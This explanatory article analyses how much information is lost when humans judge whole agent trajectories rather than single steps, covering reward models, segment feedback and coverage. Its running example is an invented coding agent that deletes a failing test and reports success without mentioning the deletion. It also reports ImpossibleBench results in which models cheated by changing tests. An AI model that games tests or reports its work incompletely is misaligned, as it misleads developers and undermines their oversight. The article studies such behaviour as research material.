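# What information is lost when humans critique whole trajectories instead of individual actions

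## What is the difference between judging a trajectory and judging an action?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. A designer has to write the rule that sets the rewards, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative in which people respond to what the system did, and the training process infers what they want from their responses. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one of several stages in training a language model, alongside a newer stage that takes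 its rewards from tasks with checkable answers.

People can judge a system's whole attempt after it finishes, or they can judge, correct or stop it at a single action. A verdict on the whole attempt does not show which actions were responsible for it, but someone judging a single action may rely on a poor guess about where that action was leading. Working out how much each action contributed to a result is called credit assignment. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a trade-off in which coarse feedback gives people more context but makes credit assignment hard, while fine-grained feedback makes it easier but is often tedious or impractical to give.

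### A run of eight steps

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. In the invented run below, a developer asks one to fix a bug, and the project already contains a test that fails because of that bug.

| Step | What the agent does | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report | It has a description of the fault |
| 2 | Reproduces the fault | The fault is real, and one test fails because of it |
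| 3 | Deletes the failing test | The project loses its only check for this fault |
| 4 | Edits the wrong file | The code now contains a useless change |
| 5 | Undoes that edit | The code is back where it stood after step 3 |
| 6 | Makes the right fix | The fault is gone |
| 7 | Runs the remaining tests | All pass, though none of them covers the fault |
| 8 | Reports success | The developer reads that the bug is fixed, and nothing about the deletion |

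The developer ends up with working code and one test fewer. If the agent had left the test alone, the test would have passed after step 6, and it would have caught the fault if a later change reintroduced it. For a developer who cares about catching it, step 3 is the root-cause step, the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. Step 4 was also a mistake, but step 5 repaired it.

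Deleting a test is realistic behavior for an agent. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so that an agent could pass only by a shortcut. They told agents to follow the task and leave the tests alone. On tasks drawn from real software projects, with a contradictory test added, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time. When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on these tasks, they mostly changed the tests. These rates come from 2025 models on tasks with no honest way to pass, so they do not carry over to everyday bugs. Users do object to this kind of behavior, however. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) reconstruct what real users wanted from recordings of their coding sessions, and one user criterion they give as an example is that the fix must not skip the failing test.

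### Rewards, returns and values

A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt, so the table shows one trajectory. A step is one action and the situation in which the agent took it. A segment is a run of consecutive steps shorter than the whole trajectory, such as steps 4 and 5. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities over the actions available in each situation.

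A reward is a number attached to a single step, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Many formulas shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The sum along a segment is its partial return. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at the last step if the bug is gone, and 0 otherwise. The return of the eight-step run is then 1.

Reward alone is a poor guide to which steps helped, since seven of the eight earned nothing. Two further quantities look ahead. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define the value of a situation as the return the agent can expect from there on if it keeps following its policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the situation in which the agent took it:

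advantage = expected return after this action − value of the situation

Suppose that just before step 4, the agent has an 80% chance of ending with the bug fixed, so the value is 0.8. Editing the wrong file cuts the chance to 60%, so that edit has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Undoing the edit raises the chance back to 80%, an advantage of +0.2. Both steps have a reward of 0.

Deleting the test in step 3 has zero advantage if it doesn't change the chance of fixing the bug, because this reward counts only whether the bug is fixed. If the reward also included a penalty for each deleted test, the advantage would be negative. So whether an action was good depends on both what happens afterwards and what the person cares about, and a learner has to infer both from the feedback.

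### From human comparisons to a reward model

A reward model is trained on human judgments to predict how good a behaviour is. Most commonly, people look at two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. A program then adjusts the reward model until the behaviours people picked tend to get higher scores, usually using the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one behaviour to the other. After that, the AI system trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, and people don't need to watch any more of its behaviour until someone wants new comparisons.

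A reward model can score each step or a whole response. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that in games and robotics, the reward model commonly assigns a number to each step, and the trajectory's score is the sum. Training therefore produces a reward for every step, even though nobody judged individual steps. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) write in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual reward model for language models gives one score to a whole response. They also point out that single scores can't represent every pattern of preferences. If most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no set of three scores can reproduce all three majorities.

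Comparisons are popular because they require little human effort. In 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, people compared clips one or two seconds long, and the amount of feedback could be as small as 1% of the number of actions the agent took.

### Six forms of feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and found that people give feedback on everything from a single action to an agent's general behavior, sometimes when the system prompts them and sometimes on their own initiative. Six forms of feedback cover most of what matters when choosing between judging trajectories and judging actions. The last column of the table shows what each form might record about the eight-step run.

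| Form | What the person sees | When they respond | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory score | The whole run, or only its result | After the end | "7 out of 10" |
| Trajectory comparison | Two runs | After both have ended | "The other run is better" |
| Step label | Each step in its situation | As it happens, or on review | Steps 3 and 4 wrong, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 right, 8 open to dispute |
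| Correction | A run, or part of one, with a flaw in it | Usually afterwards | At step 3, "keep the test and look for the cause" in place of the deletion |
| Intervention | The run so far | While the agent is acting | A stop at step 3, after which steps 4 to 8 never happen |
| Free-text critique | Whatever they have read of the run | At any time | "The fix is right, but you deleted the test that caught the bug. Put it back." |

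Trajectory scores are familiar from customer surveys, and coding agents collect them too. *Data usage*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a prompt that asks users how the session is going and records only the rating. Anthropic asks separately whether it may look at the transcript. It does not train models on these answers, but the rating has the same form as a trajectory score used in training, since it gives one number to a session that may contain hundreds of actions.

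A trajectory comparison needs a second run. Suppose the agent tries again, reads the report, reproduces the fault, makes the right fix at once, runs every test and reports success. A developer would probably prefer this five-step run. People find such choices easier than ratings and make them more consistently, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, but each choice carries little information. Each choice also takes time because the person has to follow two runs.

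Step labels depend on when the person judges and what the interface shows. A person who labels step 4 after the run has finished knows that the fix belonged in another file, while someone who labels it as the agent works has to guess. A reviewer who sees only the final code changes could spot the missing test, but would see neither the wrong edit nor its reversal.

Corrections and interventions both indicate to the agent that something should have gone differently. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a correction as an improved version of an imperfect trajectory, which a person might supply by pushing a robot's arm into place or naming a better action. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish corrections from interventions by timing. After a correction, the original and improved runs can be compared, whereas after an intervention the rest of the original run can only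 be estimated. An intervention may also give no better action, as when someone hits an emergency stop. Kaufmann and colleagues consider such stops too infrequent and too uninformative to train a reward model on their own.

Free text can point at a step, give a reason and propose a remedy in one sentence. How much of that reaches the learner depends on the processing. Metz and colleagues mention a simple translation in which a classifier reads the comment's tone and turns it into −1, 0 or +1. Applied to the comment in the table, it would throw away the reference to the test. (Kaufmann and colleagues use the word "critique" for a plain rating; here it always means written comments.)

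### Three kinds of loss

Sometimes the person knows exactly what was wrong, but nobody asks. A developer who gives the eight-step run 7 out of 10 because of the deleted test has identified the root-cause step, but the survey has no place to record it. Asking which step lowered the score would fix this.

Data from real coding sessions suggest that a session can go well overall even when the user objects to about half of the agent's turns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. A language model rated each session's overall success from 0 to 100. The mean was 73.2, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. Two human annotators gave similar averages on a sample of 100 sessions. Yet in the Claude Code sessions, which make up most of the collection, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns,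 and in another 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. Early adopters who opt into logging may object more often than most users. Their objections are also coarser than step labels. The collection has about 2 million agent tool calls and 229,000 user prompts, or nearly nine calls per prompt, so a user who pushes back is usually responding to a segment of several actions.

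Other information is recorded but has several possible explanations. The developer who prefers the five-step run may care about the test, dislike the detour through the wrong file, or just like shorter runs. An intervention at step 4 could be a reaction to the wrong edit or a late reaction to the deletion. Silence is even harder to interpret. Metz and colleagues note that when people volunteer feedback, saying nothing may amount to agreement, and Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which changing the instructions changed what trainers' silence meant. A learner that still interpreted silence the old way would draw the wrong conclusion from the same data.

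Step labels have this problem as well. Some learning methods treat a thumbs-up as a reward, others as a statement about value, and others as an advantage. If a thumbs-up on step 5 is treated as an advantage, it means that undoing the edit was better than what the agent would typically have done at that point, which is true. But a method that treats it as a reward makes undoing an edit valuable in itself. Zhang and colleagues also describe trainers who praise right actions and ignore wrong ones. Such a trainer would give +1 for step 5 and nothing for step 4, so a learner that adds up labels as rewards could gain reward by making mistakes in order to undo them. More labels of the same kind would not help, because the designer has to find out what the trainer meant.

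In the third kind of loss, the record is clear but the judgment behind it is flawed. One reviewer reads the confidently worded report at step 8, sees that the tests passed, and marks the whole run as a clean success. Another is tired, or grades more strictly in the afternoon than in the morning. Metz and colleagues list cognitive bias, drift over time and differences in how people use a scale among the faults of human feedback. Careless mistakes tend to cancel out over many judgments, but an error that most reviewers share does not, and a reward model trained on those judgments will learn it.

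Judging smaller units does not prevent this. Kaufmann and colleagues report a warning from researchers who asked people to mark where an agent made progress or fell back in a trajectory. The researchers warned that people may favour short-term actions that are easy to judge and fail to convey what they want over the long run. In the coding example, such a person would firmly mark down step 4, which did no lasting harm, and perhaps not mark down step 3.

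## How much does one verdict on a trajectory say about its actions?

Suppose a reviewer's score for a trajectory is exactly its return, and the learner has a complete log of what the agent did. The learner still can't work out what each action was worth from one run, because it has one score and several unknown values.

### One score gives one equation

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analysed a learner in this position. The learner knows which actions the agent took in which situations, and after each run it receives the sum of the rewards. An action that the agent took three times in the same situation adds its reward to the sum three times. Each scored trajectory therefore gives one linear equation:

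score = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + nₖrₖ

Here r₁ to rₖ are the unknown rewards of the k different steps the agent could take, and n₁ to nₖ are the numbers of times it took each in this run.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only two of the coding agent's steps have nonzero rewards: deleting the failing test and then fixing the bug. The agent has done both in every run so far, and every run has scored 2. Many pairs of rewards fit these scores, including the two in this table.

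| | Deleting the test | Making the fix | Total with both | Total with the fix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful deletion | −4 | +6 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose an agent makes a fix and deletes a test, and the run scores 2, the sum of the two steps' values. If both steps deserve equal credit, each is worth 1, and the agent should keep deleting tests. But the fix could also be worth 6 and the deletion −4, so that each deleted test lowers the score by four points. A thousand more runs with both steps wouldn't show which is right, since they would only repeat the same equation. A single run with the fix alone would give the fix's value, and if it scored 6, deleting the test must be worth −4.

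Until such a run appears, a learner may well settle on the wrong answer. Efroni and colleagues estimate rewards by least squares, choosing the rewards whose predicted scores come closest to the real ones. They add a small penalty on large rewards so that there is always a single solution. The penalty grows with the sum of the squared rewards, which is 2 if the actions get equal credit and 52 if deleting tests is harmful. In the coding example, this learner would therefore divide the credit almost equally and treat deleting tests as good.

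Researchers have seen similar confusions in trained systems. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examines the same problem in rewards learned from human preferences, where it can come from "distractor" features that correlate with what people want but aren't the reason they want it.

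Real scores are also noisy, so one contrasting run is rarely enough. Efroni and colleagues prove that a learner can still improve despite random noise in the rewards if it deliberately tries runs whose value is uncertain. Its total regret, the expected return it gives up compared with the best policy, grows only with the square root of the number of runs, so the average loss per run shrinks towards zero. Their proof covers tasks with a limited set of recurring situations. A coding agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, and each new run adds new unknowns along with its one equation. Learning from scores then works only if the reward model assigns similar rewards to similar steps.

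Even exact scores for every possible run don't fully determine the rewards of individual steps. In the example of the agent's wrong edit and its reversal, suppose we add 5 to the reward of any step that puts the code into the wrongly edited state, and subtract 5 from any step that takes it out of that state or ends the run there. Every run that gains 5 loses it again, so all the scores stay the same. This kind of adjustment is called potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that it is the only ambiguity left by exact scores of whole trajectories, apart from the rewards of steps that no run can reach. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so it does no harm if the rewards are used only to train an agent. But it matters to anyone who reads the learned rewards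 as judgments of single steps, because an obvious mistake could have a reward of +5.

### Comparisons leave the zero point open

People more often compare runs than score them. The Bradley-Terry formula connects their choices to returns. If R_A and R_B are the returns of runs A and B, then:

P(person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

If two trajectories have equal returns, the formula gives a 50% probability that a rater prefers either one. The probability of preferring the one with the higher return is 73% when it leads by 1 and 98% when it leads by 4. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the formula to the summed rewards of short clips, but assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

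In the coding example, suppose developers compare a run that has both steps with a run that has the fix alone. If deletion is harmful, the formula predicts that 98% will prefer the fix alone. Under equal credit it predicts 27%. A handful of such comparisons would separate the two explanations. But if both runs include a deletion, its reward cancels out of the difference, and the comparison carries no information about it. (All of this assumes that people choose by return; some researchers think that their choices follow regret instead.)

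Comparisons also have an ambiguity that exact scores don't. Add a constant c to the reward of every step. If both runs have T steps, both returns rise by Tc, and the difference stays where it was:

(R_A + Tc) − (R_B + Tc) = R_A − R_B

However many comparisons people make between equally long runs, they cannot reveal c, a constant added to the reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the learned rewards to average zero, noting that the data did not determine their overall level.

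Adding the same constant to every step's reward is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but a coding agent decides when to stop. Suppose it can fix the bug cleanly in five steps for a return of 6, or take eight steps and delete the test along the way for a return of 2. Adding 2 to every step raises the five-step return to 16 and the eight-step return to 18, so the agent now does better by deleting the test. A large enough negative constant rewards the agent for stopping early, whether or not it has fixed anything.

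Comparing runs of different lengths removes the ambiguity, since the constant then changes the difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between trajectory fragments of every length, including a single step against no step, are enough to recover the reward of every step that can occur. They assume unlimited data and a learner with an exact model of how people's choices vary. The proof depends on people being inconsistent, because how often they pick the better run shows how much better it is. For example, the gap is larger when they pick it 98% of the time than when they pick it 73% of the time. If they always picked the better run, their choices would show only which one is better.

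### Counting the bits

We can also measure a verdict by counting the possible answers. A choice among N equally likely answers carries log₂ N bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. For a run of 20 steps, a pass or fail carries at most 1 bit. A comparison also carries at most 1 bit, which has to cover two runs, and a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. If the reviewer names the first wrong step or says there is none, there are 21 possible answers, or at most about 4.4 bits. Marking every step right or wrong allows just over a million patterns, or at most 20 bits.

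All of these figures are upper limits, because they assume that every answer is equally likely. For the step labels, that would mean an agent that gets half its steps wrong, with no pattern to the errors. The last column of the table instead assumes that each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that a run passes only if all 20 steps are right.

| Feedback on 20 steps | Possible answers | Ceiling | With 5% of steps wrong |
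|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit | 0.94 bits |
| First error, or none | 21 | 4.4 bits | 3.7 bits |
| Right or wrong for every step | 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 5.7 bits |

For this agent, a full set of labels carries about six times as much information as the verdict, not 20 times. Naming the first error provides nearly two-thirds of the information in the full set. In real runs, errors depend on one another. An agent that misreads the bug report will probably get the next few steps wrong too, so the labels on those steps add little.

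Reviewer mistakes lower the figures further. If a reviewer flips the verdict at random one time in ten, the most information the verdict can carry falls from 1 bit to 0.53. That information may not be about the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that learn from final outcomes alone and finds that outcomes carry information about the steps only to the extent that the steps' correctness determines the outcome. In the coding run, the remaining tests pass whether or not the agent deletes the failing one, so a verdict based on them carries no information about the deletion.

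Passes and failures also carry different amounts of information. In a mathematical proof, where one wrong step makes the whole proof invalid, a pass from a reliable checker shows that all 20 steps are correct, while a failure rules out only one of the million possible patterns of right and wrong steps. Emadi (2026) points out in *The Critical Horizon* that such verdicts are products of the step labels rather than sums, so the linear equation no longer applies. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. If training rewards it for the number of correct steps, it can end up producing invalid proofs in which nearly every step is correct.

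Emadi's main result is that the data needed to judge an early step grows exponentially with the number of steps after it. Each later step can blur the difference between a good start and a bad one, because both may lead to similar positions. If 85% of the difference survives each step, only about 4% is left after 20. Emadi gives the example of a 50-stage semiconductor line that tests each wafer only at the end. At the 85% rate, final tests on 10,000 wafers can help judge stages up to about 47 steps back, so the line needs at least one earlier inspection. If 90% of the difference survives each stage, the limit rises to 72 stages, and final testing is enough. At the 85% rate, ten times as many wafers would extend the limit by only about 14 stages.

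How far this applies to an agent depends on the kind of error. Undoing the wrong edit immediately removes its effect on the code, so no later verdict on the code could detect it. The deleted test is still missing at the end of the run, so its signal doesn't fade however many steps follow, and a reviewer who checks the list of tests will notice.

### Cutting a run into segments

If one verdict on a whole run carries so little information, an obvious remedy is to ask for verdicts on parts of it. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, showed that a learner can improve from a single good-or-bad label per run. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, asked how much faster it learns with more labels. In their setup, a run has H steps, each with a reward between −r_max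 and r_max. They cut the run into m segments of equal length, and the learner gets feedback at the end of each segment. This ranges from one verdict on the whole trajectory (m = 1) to feedback on every step (m = H).

They consider two kinds of feedback. One is the segment's partial return plus some noise. The other is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the chance of a thumbs-up follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry formula:

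P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−partial return))

This curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, which makes long segments a problem. In a run of 20 steps with r_max = 0.5, if every step is as good as possible, the return is 10 and the chance of a thumbs-down is about 1 in 22,000. If the agent replaces one step with the worst possible one, the return drops to 9 and the chance rises to about 1 in 8,100. A learner would need many thousands of runs to notice the difference. A thumbs-up on the perfect run carries less than a thousandth of a bit of information.

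If a trajectory is split into four segments of five steps, a perfect segment has a partial return of 2.5 and gets a thumbs-up 92% of the time. One bad step lowers that to 82%, a difference that would be clear after a few hundred labels.

Du and colleagues turn this into a bound on regret. Their algorithm finds the rewards that best explain the thumbs so far, adds random noise in proportion to its uncertainty so that it keeps exploring, and then plays the policy that is best under those rewards. Its guarantee contains the factor:

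exp(H · r_max / 2m)

For 20 steps and r_max = 0.5, the factor is about 148 with one segment and 3.5 with four. It comes from the slope of the curve, which is roughly exp(−x) when the partial return is x, so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows like exp(x). The largest possible x is H · r_max / m. The formula divides this by 2 because regret grows with the square root of the number of labels needed.

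A better algorithm could not get rid of the factor. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound, a level of regret that no algorithm can beat on every task, and it contains nearly the same exponential. In the hard tasks used for their proof, every action is good. The best action gives a reward of r_max and leads to a state that keeps giving r_max, while the other actions give slightly less throughout, so nearly every segment gets a thumbs-up whatever the agent does. The bound applies only after a large number of episodes, which grows exponentially with segment length, so it describes the difficulty of finding the very best policy rather than a decent one.

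With summed scores, by contrast, the regret doesn't depend on the number of segments, m, apart from logarithmic terms. More segments give more scores, but each one covers fewer steps. Suppose each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. A single score for 20 steps then has a variance of 20. Four segment scores have a variance of 5 each, and when the learner adds them up to estimate the return of the run, the variance is 20 again. Policies are compared by the return of the whole run, so the extra scores help the learner little.

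They can still be very useful for finding a fault. In the coding example, separate scores for steps 1 to 4 and steps 5 to 8 would be −4 and +6, which exposes the deletion without any new run. The learner in Du and colleagues' proof gains little from this because it chooses its own runs, and its algorithm begins by trying a deliberately varied set of policies. Someone who has only a fixed collection of old logs, in which the deletion and the fix always occur together, would gain a great deal. (A varied enough collection of whole-run verdicts might also do the job.)

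Du and colleagues tested both results in small simulated tasks, with feedback generated by the formulas rather than by people. With thumbs, runs of 100 steps and r_max = 0.5, regret over 30,000 episodes fell rapidly as the number of segments rose from 1 to 100. With summed scores, it barely changed. The factor for these settings falls from about 72 billion to 1.3, but regret over 30,000 episodes can't vary that much. The plots therefore confirm the direction of the effect but not the exponential rate.

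### Larger tasks and uneven segments

The 2025 proofs treat every combination of situation and action as a separate unknown, which is impractical for large tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, instead describe each step by a fixed list of features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner then only has to learn the weights, however many situations there are. The same exponential factor appears for thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, again with a matching lower bound, and finer segments again help almost not at all when the feedback is a summed score.

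Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose where to cut the run. Each segment adds a term to the regret bound that grows exponentially with the segment's length, so one long segment can dominate the total. In the 20-step example, using segments of 17, 1, 1 and 1 steps instead of four segments of five makes the sum of these terms about nine times larger. For a given number of segments, equal lengths give the best guarantee. Emadi similarly concludes that inspections should be evenly spaced if every stage blurs the signal equally, and closer together where the signal fades faster. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better method could gain from cutting at meaningful points, such as the end of a subtask. Human reviewers might well prefer such cuts, but the mathematics doesn't account for their preferences.

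The thumbs experiments used runs of 24 steps with an r_max of 0.1. Regret fell substantially as the number of segments went from 1 to 24. With four or six segments, equal lengths did best, and regret was generally higher when the cuts were more uneven. But rewards this small hardly reach the flat part of the curve. Even a perfect run gets a thumbs-up only 92% of the time, and the factor goes from 3.3 to just 1.05. The learner with 24 segments also received 24 times as many labels as the learner with one. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from escaping the flat part.

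### More labels or better ones

The number of labels matters because people have to supply them. Liu and colleagues' lower bound contains the square root of m as well as the exponential factor, so it allows a rough correction. The table applies this correction to the example with 20 steps and r_max = 0.5. The last two columns show relative regret per run, and lower numbers are better.

| Segments per run | Exponential factor | Same number of runs | Same number of labels |
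|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 14 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 26 |

Labelling every step does slightly better than using four segments if runs are hard to collect and labels are easy to get, but four segments do better than 20 if labels are harder to get. These figures are for the hardest tasks, and the only thing they include about the person is the number of labels. Asking for more labels can also change the answers. Efroni and colleagues give the example of someone testing an app, who may become more negative about it as they lose patience with the questions.

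The flat part of the curve is also a smaller problem than it seems, because its position depends on the reviewer's standard. In Du and colleagues' model, a return of zero always has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. If a stricter reviewer's 50% point were at a return of 9.5, runs with returns of 10 and 9 would get a thumbs-up 62% and 38% of the time, and a learner could tell them apart quickly. But the learner would also have to work out what the reviewer's standard was and whether it changed as the agent improved.

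When a rater compares two runs, each is judged against the other instead of a fixed standard. If their returns differ by 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better run a 73% chance of winning, however high both returns are. But when one run is very good and the other very bad, the result is so predictable that it provides as little information as a thumbs-up on a perfect run.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this observation to design a training method for language models in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. Earlier methods often compared the current model's answers with those of the original model. Once the current model is much better, it wins nearly every time, and the comparisons stop helping it improve. Chen and colleagues periodically replace the comparison model with a newly trained one, so that the two models stay closer in quality.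 They prove that the number of comparisons needed then grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially. For a range of 10, the seventh power is ten million, while exp(10) is about 22,000, so ignoring constants, the new guarantee is better only for larger ranges.

Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent directly, with a reward model as the judge instead of people. After two rounds of training, a model that had learned from pairs of its own recent answers beat the original model 86.95% of the time, and one that had learned from comparisons with the original model's answers beat it 86.83% of the time. The first model's average reward was higher, at −3.35 against −4.09. The full method was only slightly better than two existing methods, with a final win rate on held-out prompts of 73.3%, against 73.0% and 72.4%.

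## Can the missing credit be recovered from many trajectories?

A single score gives a learner one equation with many unknown rewards, but a company's logs may hold thousands of scored runs. If those runs differ in the right ways, the learner can infer from their scores which actions lead to good results, even though nobody judged the actions individually. The number of runs needed depends on what the logs contain and how the score combines the steps.

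### What the logs have to contain

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two learners that both work from a fixed set of old runs. With outcome supervision, the learner gets only the total reward of each run. With process supervision, it gets the reward of every step. Either learner has to use runs from an old policy to judge a new one, so the old runs need to contain the steps that the new policy would take. This is called coverage, and the usual measure of it is a ratio:

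C = the largest value, over all steps, of (how often the new policy takes the step) / (how often the old policy took it)

A low C means good coverage. Suppose the old coding agent left the failing test in place in 5% of its runs, and the new agent always leaves it there. The new agent then makes the fix with the test still present at least 20 times as often, so C is at least 20. If the old agent always deleted the test, C is infinite, and no number of old runs will help.

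Now suppose every run has H steps and a return between 0 and 1, and the true rewards are among N candidates that the learner considers. It picks the candidate whose totals best fit n scored runs. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's estimate of the new policy's expected return is off by no more than a constant times:

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

The number of runs needed therefore grows with H³ and with C, and halving the permitted error quadruples it. Process supervision also needs data in proportion to C. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H. Those factors can still be large, since H³ is 8,000 for a run of 20 steps.

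Earlier analyses suggested something much worse because they compared how often the two policies produce each whole trajectory. Suppose an old agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices by flipping a coin, and a new agent always makes the right ones. The new agent takes each right step twice as often, so C is 2, but it produces the perfect trajectory about a million times as often.

The theorem also gives a practical method. The learner fits step rewards to half of the scored runs, uses the fit to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and passes the completed runs to any algorithm that expects step rewards. This simple version needs good coverage of every policy the learner might choose, because a policy that the logs hardly cover could look better than it is. A pessimistic learner, which lowers its estimates for policies whose value is uncertain, needs good coverage only of the best policy.

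### Why errors in the rewards don't spread

Errors in the credit assigned to each step can cancel in the old runs, as in the earlier example where equal credit and a harmful deletion both fit the same scores. A new policy that takes only one of the two steps could then look much better or worse than it is.

The key step in the proof limits how often this can happen. Suppose many old runs pass through the same situation, and what happens next depends only on that situation, not on how the agent got there. The old runs then combine different beginnings with different endings. Say that two beginnings, A and B, and two endings, C and D, give the right total in all four combinations. The errors in A and B must be equal, because both give the right total when followed by C. The errors in C and D are equal for the same reason. Every beginning therefore has the same error and every ending has the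 opposite one, so a new policy that passes through the same situation also gets the right total.

In real data the totals are only roughly right, so the proof uses variances. Once the situation is fixed, the beginning and the ending of a run are independent, so the variances of their errors add up. If the error in the total varies little, the errors in both parts must also vary little. Situations where the total error varies a lot must be rare in the old runs, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often. Jia and colleagues apply this argument at each of the H steps.

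The theorem guarantees good estimates of whole policies, but potential shaping can still leave the learned reward for a single step badly wrong.

A similar guarantee holds when people compare trajectories and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It also covers direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The error bound gains a factor of V · exp(2V), where V is the largest possible return, so raising V from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by more than 200. Jia and colleagues consider this exponential a basic feature of the Bradley-Terry formula. Chen, Chen and colleagues avoided it by repeatedly comparing models of similar quality, but a learner with a fixed set of comparisons can't do that.

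### Where the guarantee stops

The argument about beginnings and endings works only if different runs can reach the same situation. For a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the situation is all the text so far, so two runs that differ early on can never reach the same situation later. In the example with 20 choices, the situation before the last choice would include the previous 19, and C would rise from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for such models their measure of coverage is essentially the same as the old one. Learning then depends on the reward model giving similar texts similar rewards, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

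Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate the polynomial increase in runs more exactly. They assume that each step's reward ranges from 0 to 1 and that the verdict is a noisy estimate of the sum. Learning from verdicts then takes on the order of H⁴ runs, compared with H³ for step rewards, so a 20-step task requires 20 times as many runs, ignoring constants. Jia and colleagues scale returns differently, so their H³ isn't comparable. No algorithm can avoid this increase on every task, even with good coverage and only two actions per step. In the earlier results on segments, finer feedback hardly helped with summed scores, but the learner in that setting could choose its own runs.

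The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of steps if a run passes only when every step is right. If the old agent set the 20 switches of a combination lock at random, each right setting would appear in half of the runs, so coverage would be excellent. But only about one run in a million would open the lock, and the failed runs would provide almost no information. With a label on each switch, a single run would be enough. Ren and Xie prove that for tasks of this kind with 20 steps, no learner can be sure of getting within 1/8 of the best success rate from fewer than about 260,000 runs.

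We could turn this verdict into a sum by adding "no mistakes so far" to the description of each situation and rewarding only the last step. That would satisfy the first theorem's assumption about sums, but coverage would drop sharply because hardly any of the old runs reach the last step without a mistake.

An agent that learns while acting can collect runs that its logs lack. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can learn from outcomes with about H times as many runs as a comparable method needs with step rewards. This assumes that some mixture of runs would cover every policy reasonably well. They also construct two-step tasks for which no such mixture exists. If d is the number of unknown parameters in the reward, the number of runs needed for these tasks grows with d² when the agent sees a reward after each step, but exponentially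 in d when it sees only the total. The step rewards have a structure that lets the agent generalise to actions it has never tried, and adding the two rewards together hides that structure.

Chen and colleagues show that fitting the rewards first can also fail when the learner has to explore, because it can get stuck in a region where its own runs never expose the mistake. Their algorithm instead fits rewards and values together, which requires repeatedly solving a difficult optimisation problem. They found a simpler method for tasks in which each action has a predictable result. In general, though, having enough information in the data doesn't mean that a computer can extract it in reasonable time.

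### A claimed gap between the two kinds of supervision

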